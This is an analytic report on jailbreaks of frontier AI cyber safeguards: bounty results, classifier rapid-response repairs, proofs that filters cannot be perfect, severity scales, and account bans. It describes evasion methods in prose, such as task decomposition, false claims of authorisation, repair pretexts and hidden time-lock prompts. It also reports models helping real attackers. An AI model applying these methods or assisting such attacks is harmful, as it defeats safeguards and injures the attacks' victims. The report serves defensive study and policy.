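0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tested Fable 5 against known jailbreaks from its catalogue. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, says that 11 of them worked on the model's first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

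Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, the cost of the attacks or the kind of help they obtained. So the counts can't be converted into success rates, and some of the 11 jailbreaks may have had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Hall also attributes the government's order to a jailbreak that spread on social media, but Anthropic, Kahn and CNAS all link the order to Amazon's findings.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers could submit cyber jailbreaks for review. No results from this programme appear to be public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, an upgraded model released on September 1, says the company had found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, the most severe kind on its draft scale. It describes jailbreaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". In June, Anthropic had said that nobody had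 found a universal jailbreak. The two statements use different standards, and the later one does not rule out serious jailbreaks below the critical level.

The classifiers for Fable 5.1 reached the top score in Anthropic's test of whether they flag harmful cyber requests. Anthropic also trained them on attacks from its own automated red-teamers and gave more weight to long tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that resistance to automated attacks did not improve steadily from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, although the attacking model also changed between rounds.

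### Fewer false positives, and a different rule

Anthropic had promised to reduce the false positives, and it began with biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that an update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Such a large cut was possible because Fable 5 had launched with safeguards that diverted most biology and chemistry requests. The update shows that a developer can loosen a safeguard after release as well as tighten it, though it doesn't show that cyber false positives are equally easy to remove.

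The main change to the cyber safeguards came with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Developers had complained about these interventions. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios the interruptions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

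| Version | Finding flaws in source code | Writing exploits | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 9 | Often blocked, but the Amazon technique got through | Meant to be blocked, but the technique obtained one demonstration | All classifiers together triggered in under 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5, July 1 | Amazon technique blocked in over 99% of cases | Meant to be blocked | More than at launch during routine coding |
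| Fable 5.1, September 1 | Allowed for everyone | Meant to be blocked | Fewer than Fable 5 at launch |

Anthropic says Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did even before the repair. Its safeguards have a wide safety margin, so they still triggered more often than those of Opus 5, another Claude model.

The drop in interventions probably comes from both more accurate classifiers and a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that customers usually receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The 60% figure doesn't separate the two causes, so it doesn't show how much more accurate the classifiers became.

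The new rule allows most of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June. Fable 5 had refused to review their source code for security problems, so they presented the job as a repair. Fable 5.1 is meant to accept such a review from any user, so finding those flaws would no longer require a jailbreak, though getting the exploit demonstration still would.

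## Can repairs keep pace with new jailbreaks?

Repairs can keep pace with jailbreaks that resemble ones the developer has already seen. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test in which a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to train and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But attackers also look for weaknesses that no earlier attack revealed, and computer scientists have proved that some kinds of safeguard can't rule out such weaknesses.

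How much this matters depends on how soon the developer learns of a jailbreak and how much harm an attacker can do before the repair arrives.

### From a report to a repaired classifier

A repair can't start until the developer knows about the jailbreak. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, are one way to find out. In 2025 Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid more for those that worked on more questions and got better answers. If a skilled person needs 50 hours to find one, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. Criminals might pay more, so Anthropic also hired firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and said it might raise the rewards if buyers there outbid it.

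Researchers who report a jailbreak can't count on the developer to fix it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and don't promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers, so outsiders without such contacts probably fare worse.

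Criminals don't report their jailbreaks, so developers also have to look for them in their own traffic. Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026, having Claude assess its own conversations has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Anthropic has used the results to improve its other classifiers.

The developer then reproduces the jailbreak. Suppose a reading app's assistant must never give away the ending of a detective novel, and someone reports that it will write a crossword clue whose answer is the murderer's name. The developer's staff check that this works, try it on other novels and see whether the clues identify the murderer.

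One example is not enough to train a classifier, because the classifier might learn to block only that novel or that sentence. A language model writes hundreds of variants with other novels, other kinds of puzzle and different wording. The developer trains the classifier on these and on harmless requests, including some for ordinary crossword clues. The developer then tests it on attacks and harmless requests that were not used in training, and puts it on its servers.

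### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works. The researchers tested six known kinds of jailbreak against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a classifier that checked requests. They gave the defence one successful example of each kind of jailbreak. A language model then made 1,000 attempts at writing variants of each kind.

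The researchers tried five ways of using these variants, and retraining the classifier worked best. They tested it on new attacks of the same form and on attacks of a modified form that the defence hadn't seen:

| Attacks after the repair | Average cut in success rate | Share of earlier successes that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Same form as the example | 99.6% | about 1 in 250 |
| Modified form | 93.6% | about 1 in 16 |

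When the classifier trained only on the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two tests. Training on the full set of variants reduced that to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less consistently.

In another method, a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to search for. Against the familiar attacks, this worked nearly as well as retraining, but it did much worse against the modified ones. Such a filter is easy to evade because it matches the wording of an attack rather than its purpose.

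Retraining the classifier only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. But the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the classifier probably performed better in this test than it would on a new product's traffic.

The experiment also made the developer's job easier in two ways. The researchers assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if not in time to stop the answer. And they chose the modified attacks themselves, so nobody studied the repaired classifier to find a way around it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to design attacks against it.

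### How fast Anthropic can respond

Anthropic later tried the same method on human-written attacks. It took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its early classifiers and split them by date. A classifier trained on variants of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%.

This test is more realistic because the developer had to use past attacks to prepare for later ones. But the people who wrote the later prompts were still attacking the old classifier. Their prompts show how attackers' methods changed over time, but not how attackers would respond to this repair.

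Training is a small part of the time a repair takes:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Train a new classifier | 30–40 minutes |
| Evaluate it | 1–2 hours |
| Put it into service | Sometimes days |
| Whole repair, if adjusting the classifiers is enough | Often 1–10 days |
| Whole repair, if the attack calls for a new kind of defence | Weeks to months |

The June 2026 repair of Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The repair took about two weeks, including a review with the government and Amazon.

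Fast repairs can also make a classifier less accurate. The retrained classifier wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Five repairs that each added 3.6 percentage points would raise the rate from 17.9% to about 36%. Anthropic expects that training on additional harmless biology questions would prevent most of this increase, but making and testing those questions also takes time.

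The company predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks for weapons questions would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. That would still be up to 37 to 73 days a year. A rough formula shows what such a prediction depends on:

share of days exposed ≈ days needed for a repair ÷ days between new public jailbreaks

If a new jailbreak appears every 30 days and each repair takes three days, the model is exposed 10% of the time. If each repair takes ten days, it is exposed a third of the time. A developer can therefore keep pace either by repairing faster or by making new jailbreaks rarer.

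The formula measures exposure from when a jailbreak becomes public. If a criminal finds one and keeps it secret, the exposure lasts until the developer notices. Anthropic considered this unlikely because the criminal would have to find the jailbreak well before all the bounty hunters, red-teamers and hobbyists. That argument is weaker for cyberattacks, since UK AISI's experts needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's cyber safeguards in 2026.

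### When the attacker responds to the defence

The experiments above don't cover attackers who adapt to the repair. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections and reports that adaptive attacks could bypass them.

This is consistent with the rapid-response results, because a repair can stop nearly all existing attacks and still fail against one written to defeat it. Developers should therefore expect the attack success rate to rise again after a repair as attackers learn about the new classifier.

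The developer of a hosted model can respond to each new attack, whereas a published defence stays fixed. But a few rounds of repairs may not be enough. UK AISI, which had inside knowledge of the safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round.

Anthropic expects its safeguards to become more robust as it repairs them, because training against one kind of jailbreak has sometimes protected against quite different kinds. If they do, each new jailbreak should take longer to find than the last. A record of the hours testers needed in each round would show whether this is happening, but a count of repaired jailbreaks would not, because that count also rises when attackers find new ones easily.

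### Behaviour that training leaves possible

Some researchers have asked whether a developer could ever finish the job. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied models whose only protection is training or a protective system prompt. They describe such a model as a mixture of a badly behaved model and a well-behaved one:

model = *α* × badly behaved part + (1 − *α*) × well-behaved part

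Training makes *α*, the weight of the badly behaved part, very small. But a prompt can change the balance, because a language model adapts to the text it is continuing. If *α* is above zero, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will bring the bad behaviour out. The length that is sufficient, in sentences, is

(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

Here *β* measures how strongly each sentence can shift the balance, and *ε* is how far the result may fall short of fully bad behaviour. Because the length grows with the logarithm of 1/*α*, even a huge improvement in training adds little to it.

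Suppose the odds of bad behaviour start at one in a million, and each sentence of the right prompt multiplies them by 20. After five sentences the odds are 3.2 to 1 in favour. If better training cuts the starting odds a thousandfold, an attacker needs only a little over two more sentences to reach the same odds.

A protective system prompt provides similarly limited help. According to the theory, an attacker can overcome it with a prompt whose length grows roughly in proportion to the system prompt's.

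The proof needs strong assumptions. The model's two parts must differ enough for each further sentence of the prompt to shift the balance between them, and the badly behaved part must stay bad whatever the prompt says. Nobody knows how to separate a real model into such parts, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it in place of the bad part. The ordinary Llama 2 began to misbehave after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. However, the behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and a rude answer is much easier to get from a model than correct code for a cyberattack.

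The theorem also doesn't cover how long an attacker would take to find the right prompt. It doesn't cover classifiers, which can stop a bad answer after the model has produced it, and it wouldn't apply if training removed a behaviour completely. It is still a reason not to rely on refusal training alone, however good the training becomes.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless parts

A classifier may fail even if it judges every message correctly. In the detective novel example, a reader could ask in separate conversations who had a key to the library, who was left-handed and who lied about the train. No single answer gives away the ending, but someone who knows which clues matter can work it out by combining the answers.

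Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that harmful software can also be built from parts that each have ordinary uses. Blocking every part that could contribute to something harmful would make the model almost useless to programmers.

This approach works only if the attacker knows which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is allowed to print any letter of the alphabet. An attacker could extract any forbidden text from it letter by letter, but only someone who already had the text would know which letters to ask for. The method therefore helps an expert who wants to save time more than a beginner who needs a plan, though it may also help beginners if the model explains how the parts fit together.

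The same paper contains two more general results. One uses Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can examine any possible program and always determine whether it has a given kind of behaviour, so no filter can correctly identify every harmful program. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but real antivirus software also struggles to judge what a program will do. Antivirus software is still worth having because it catches many harmful programs, though not all.

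The other result applies to filters that check only the model's answer. If the user and the model can share a code that the filter can't decode, any harmless-looking answer might be a harmful one in disguise, so the filter could stop every disguised answer only by blocking everything. The result assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result about answers doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifiers do. They didn't consider detectors that read a model's internal state. They recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, by limiting who can use a system and monitoring what those users do. Monitoring across conversations could in principle connect the separate parts, though it would miss any that came from another company's model.

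### Filters weaker than the model

Developers normally want a classifier to use much less computing power than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can cause the classifier to miss some jailbreaks no matter how much it is retrained.

They use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. A common version starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*:

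*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

With *r* = 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut by dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculating 2⁴ = 16. Anyone can factorise 77, but if *n* has hundreds of digits, only the person who made it is likely to know the factors. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so using more computers doesn't help.

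In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides it in a prompt that looks just like an innocent one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter has to decide much sooner, so it can't tell the two prompts apart. Training the filter on more examples doesn't help, because it still wouldn't have enough time.

However, Ball and colleagues built their imaginary model to look for time-lock puzzles and obey what it found inside them, and they accept that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that such a model could exist, but it doesn't show that Claude or GPT behaves this way. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal activations. The linear probes in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's classifiers read those activations, so the theorem doesn't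 apply to them, though this doesn't prove that they are safe.

A related theorem shows that a filter that checks a model's answers may fail, even if it has more computing power than the model, when the harm in an answer is hard enough to recognise. The theorem applies only to models that deliberately hide harm, and it doesn't apply when the harm is obvious, as in an explicit guide to making a known weapon.

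Ball and colleagues answer the objection that their argument is artificial with an example from finance. Experts had considered a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network merely theoretical until 2016, when a thief used it to steal more than $60 million. A more everyday example of the problem they describe is a capable model that can read a language its smaller monitor can't, although a stronger monitor would help in that case.

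Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof, broader than the earlier results, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Like those results, it establishes that a gap exists but not how long an attacker would take to find it.

### Making jailbreaks expensive enough

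An imperfect safeguard can still be useful if getting past it takes more time or money than the attacker is willing to spend. Locks and safes work on the same principle. The theoretical results don't refute this argument, because they give little information about how much time or money an attacker needs.

Anthropic's 2025 public challenge gives an idea of how much work jailbreaking takes. The four people who passed all eight levels spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none spent less than an estimated 33. After passing seven levels, they needed at least three more hours for the last one.

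After each repair, an attacker has to find a new jailbreak. Suppose a project needs a jailbroken model for six weeks, each jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, and the developer blocks each one after five days. The attacker would need nine jailbreaks and about 450 hours of work. Account bans can add to that work by interrupting repeated attempts. But if the developer never notices the first jailbreak, the attacker doesn't have to find another.

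The calculation also assumes that the attacker needs help for weeks. Anthropic made this assumption about weapons projects and admitted that its protection was weaker if a few answers were enough. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid repairs where a single answer could do great damage.

Some cyberattacks can succeed before a developer repairs the jailbreak that made them possible. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra needed as little as 5 hours 18 minutes to break into a test network. Even a repair within one day would come too late for the first victim of an attack that fast, though it could protect later ones. Against quick attacks, a developer has to rely mainly on the safeguards already in place.

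Competing models also limit what repairs can achieve. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four leading models to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. If one model costs $10,000 to jailbreak and an equally capable one costs $100, repairing the first changes little for an attacker who can use either. The repair still protects the first developer's reputation, and it matters a great deal if the repaired model can do things the others can't.

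### Deciding what to repair first

A developer with several reported jailbreaks has to decide which are urgent. Software companies have long faced the same problem and often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft of a similar scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it with Anthropic.

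The scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for findings that are merely informational, and CJS-1 to CJS-4 run from low through medium and high to critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of the scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score requires expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
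- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little skill and effort someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, scores zero.

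A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other criteria. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if the technique has exposed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon.

A jailbreak's rating can change over time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today is CJS-0. A rating therefore needs a date. It can also rise if somebody publishes a technique that was secret when reviewers scored it.

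The Amazon finding would probably have rated low on the scale. If Anthropic is right that many weaker models could do everything in the report, the jailbreak added no capability and was CJS-0. A government that accepted the scale might then have seen no need to restrict the model. But that would have depended on whether officials trusted Anthropic's comparison, which was part of the dispute.

### Another set of axes

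CNAS proposed its own axes four days before Anthropic announced its plan for a scale. They overlap with Anthropic's but leave out one consideration and add another:

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker now do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does the jailbreak work on? | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Universality, within one field or across several |
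| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does it take to use? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis, though diffusion covers how many people could reproduce it |
| Does it work in long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth, from a single exchange to long work as an agent |

For cyberattacks, a scale for rating jailbreaks should score depth separately, meaning how long a jailbreak keeps working during an attack. A jailbreak that gets one answer and then fails is much less useful than one that keeps working while a model breaks into a network. Anthropic's scale might reflect this through capability gain or ease of weaponisation, but two reviewers could easily treat it differently.

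The proposals also differ on who should be in charge. CNAS wants CAISI and the US National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test it on other developers' models. The government would then choose a response based on the jailbreak's severity, from a repair to identity checks or the withdrawal of public access. Such testing would have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic ran its own comparison with other models while its product was offline. But the government would have to handle reports quickly, or its review could take longer than the repair.

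Resilient Cyber questions whether a severity score such as CVSS is a good guide to action. CVSS describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether attackers are using it or what they could reach through it. Research cited in the article found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS.

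Jailbreak scores could have the same weakness as CVSS scores. A technique that works on a shop's chat assistant may also work on an agent with access to a company's live systems, where it could do far more damage. The developer can give the technique one score, but each product builder has to work out what the technique would mean for its own product. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because few organisations adapted CVSS scores to their own systems.

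The article also argues that people are unlikely to trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It favours an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scale called AIVSS. The author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic was still calling its scale a draft when it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared industry scale would make developers' ratings easier to compare, but it wouldn't assign the rating to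 anyone independent of the developers.

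## Do usage policies and account checks stop what filters miss?

Usage policies and account checks stop some attackers, but often only after a theft. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the group's accounts over the next ten days, but the group had broken into a few of its targets.

Banning an account also does little to stop someone who can open another or steal one. So developers have begun to check who their users are before giving them access to a model's riskiest cyber abilities.

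### What an account can reveal

A filter checks one request or conversation at a time, but a usage policy covers all of a customer's use, so the developer can review weeks of requests from one account and act on the pattern.

Suppose an account asks a model to list the computers on a hotel's network on Monday, help reset an administrator's password on Wednesday, and write a script that sorts guests' booking records on Friday. The hotel's own technician might need any of these. But if the same account makes these requests for 15 unrelated hotels in a month, it is much less likely to belong to an honest technician.

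Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud run through a network of fake dating apps. The operators used Claude to pose as invented people, generating roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Their instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and the exchanges didn't reveal that paying users believed they had met someone real. Harmless paperwork can also expose an operation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence campaign in which accounts asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that discussed how the operators hid their activity.

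Once an account passes a set level of cyber risk, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes by hand. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for verified access, withdraw the strongest cyber abilities, or close the account. It may also act against dual-use work it would otherwise allow if the user shows malicious intent or keeps moving towards something harmful.

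According to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's investigators also work from public information and tips from partners. They try to identify who is behind an account, ban it, and use what they learned to improve the other safeguards.

### When the customer is a product builder

A product builder accepts the usage policy in its contract with the developer, and normally has to hold its own users to the same rules. Someone who chats with the garden shop's assistant has an agreement with the shop but often none with the developer. If that person asks for malicious software, the developer can penalise the shop but usually has no name, login or payment card for the user.

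This makes patterns harder to interpret. One attacker among 10,000 honest customers barely changes the shop's overall traffic, and fifty curious customers who each ask one odd question may look like a single persistent attacker.

The user identifiers described at the start of this report reduce the problem, but OpenAI doesn't require every product to send them. Their effectiveness also depends on the product's own sign-up process. If the shop lets anyone chat without logging in, a suspended customer can return a minute later under a new identifier.

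OpenAI has closer arrangements with some customers whose products handle a lot of coding or security work. These customers either preserve content that OpenAI's classifiers flag as a severe cyber risk, so that OpenAI staff can investigate it, or share information about threats. Most product builders have little cyber traffic and no such arrangement.

### How much a ban costs an attacker

Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. Someone who makes 100 attempts from one account will succeed at least once with a probability of

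1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose the developer bans an account after five blocked attempts. The chance of a success before the ban is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

The attacker therefore needs about 1 ÷ 0.049 ≈ 20 accounts per success. The average number of attempts is still 100, so the ban's only effect is that the attacker must set up these accounts. At $3 each, they cost about $60. If each one requires a different person's identity documents, getting them is a serious obstacle.

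A stricter rule that banned accounts after one blocked attempt would force the attacker to use about 100 accounts. But bans would also affect honest users. If a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of a penetration tester's requests, the tester will reach five blocks after about 250 requests, perhaps within days. This is one reason to start with closer monitoring or an invitation to verify, and to keep bans for clearer cases.

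Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, so they probably have a better chance with their twentieth account than with their first. Once they find a jailbreak that works, they can reuse it, and the next success may take one attempt instead of 100. Other links between attempts help the developer. Repeating a hopeless request gains the attacker nothing, and if a new account shares a payment card or internet address with earlier ones, the developer may be able to ban it before its fifth attempt.

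The rule also counts only blocked attempts. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware author who signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code. A five-strike rule would probably never have applied to these accounts. OpenAI still detected the activity, banned the accounts and worked with the site hosting the malware to take it down. It found no evidence that the malware had spread widely.

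A richer adversary can keep buying accounts. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Alibaba was copying Claude's abilities into its own models, not attacking computers. But if 4.9% of accounts achieved a jailbreak, 5,000 accounts would produce about 245.

### What developers found, and how late

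Account monitoring caught the spying campaign of September 2025, but only after much of the activity had taken place. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked acceptable separately. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work and, at the peak, carried out several operations per second.

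The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, whereas a check on single requests would miss that kind of signal. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so we don't know how long the group worked unnoticed. Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers somewhat, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, and the operators had to check its results.

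A year later, Anthropic reported on cases that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It doesn't date each detection, but it describes the damage:

| Attackers | Targets | Harm before Anthropic stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Stole mail from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
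| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Many companies, including an airline and an energy company | Took over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations | Took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations connected with European politics | Got into at least 14 and took an estimated 12–26 gigabytes of data |

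In each case Anthropic enforced its policy by finding and closing the accounts, but too late to protect the victims. One of the ShinyHunters break-ins took only hours from first access to bulk theft. In another, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so even a same-day ban might not have helped.

Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and all the cases involved weaker Claude models. Strong safeguards are one plausible reason. The company says that Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and Anthropic may have missed attackers who got past the model's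 safeguards.

The totals are hard to interpret because a rise could mean more misuse, better detection or both. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year or so. It left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to study. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks since February 2024, a figure that includes scams and propaganda.

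OpenAI judged in that October 2025 report that attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Google's findings from the following spring are more worrying. Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, writes that Google's threat researchers had for the first time identified a criminal using an exploit that they believed AI had helped develop, which targeted a previously unknown flaw. Google Cloud also reports that a group it calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert while the group researched flaws in devices such as internet routers.

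Each developer sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. A request that looks innocent to one company might look different beside the requests the same person sent to another. Developers share some of this information, but usually after one of them has become suspicious.

### Logs from the attackers' side

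Developers' reports can include only the misuse that somebody detected. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco, collected a different sample from prompt logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. The logs came from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) concludes that safeguards gave little protection. Most of the attackers used no sophisticated jailbreak. They often just claimed to own the target or have permission, and the model accepted this without proof. Others spread the work over several sessions, which a check on one conversation can miss but a check on the whole account might catch.

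Refusals sometimes came too late. One user said they were testing the defences of a home network, and the model built a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object when the conversation suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already finished the basic tool.

Another attacker switched to a model without safeguards after the first one refused. The second model helped copy a database with details of more than 1,300 users. Account bans don't stop someone who runs an open-weight model privately.

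A French-speaking operator turned public research on a known software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The target list contained 9,180 internet-connected systems, and the stolen files came from 54. Talos recovered the operator's instructions to the AI tool but not the conversations, so nobody can tell whether the model ever refused.

In some cases, models refused to run certain exploits and asked several users for written authorisation. But in other conversations, a short claim of ownership was enough to start an attack on a website's passwords. In one such project, the attacker tried about 1.9 million passwords and none worked. Some of the logs seem to come from researchers who had permission to look for flaws.

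These are case studies, and Talos doesn't calculate how often attackers succeeded. The collection also over-represents careless attackers, since careful ones don't leave their logs on the open internet. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) quotes Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos, who had hoped for more protection but acknowledged that models have to support professional security researchers.

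Outsiders have found other logs. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that the security company OpenAnalysis recovered more than 1,000 sessions from one compromised server. The attacker had presented real break-ins as authorised tests.

Researchers could use such logs to estimate how many attackers developers miss. If they recovered logs from 50 attackers and developers had already banned 30 of them, the developers' detection rate would be roughly 60%. Talos doesn't publish that comparison, and it would probably overstate the detection rate, because attackers who expose their own logs are likely to be easier to catch.

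### Stolen accounts

Account checks depend on the account's owner being the person using it. Software identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, a secret string the developer uses to determine which customer to charge. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as that customer.

Anthropic reports that attackers constantly search public code, mobile apps and websites for keys that companies have left exposed. A stolen key is worth money, gives the thief computing at the owner's expense and makes the activity appear to come from the owner. The French-speaking activist in the table ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, spreading requests across them to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

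In these cases a ban first harms the key's owner. If the key belongs to the garden shop, closing the account shuts down the shop's assistant, while the thief moves on to another key. Replacing the stolen key works better, but the developer or the shop has to notice the theft.

### Verified access for defenders

Verified access starts with the person's identity and purpose. OpenAI introduced its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By May it had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes:

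| Level | Intended work |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with ordinary access | General use and programming |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised penetration testing and similar work, with stricter identity checks and controls |

Someone with ordinary access who asks for a demonstration of a published flaw gets a refusal or a safer alternative. A verified defender can get the demonstration, but this middle level of access still blocks requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. The Daybreak Blue results for GPT-6 Astra showed that the benefit can be very large.

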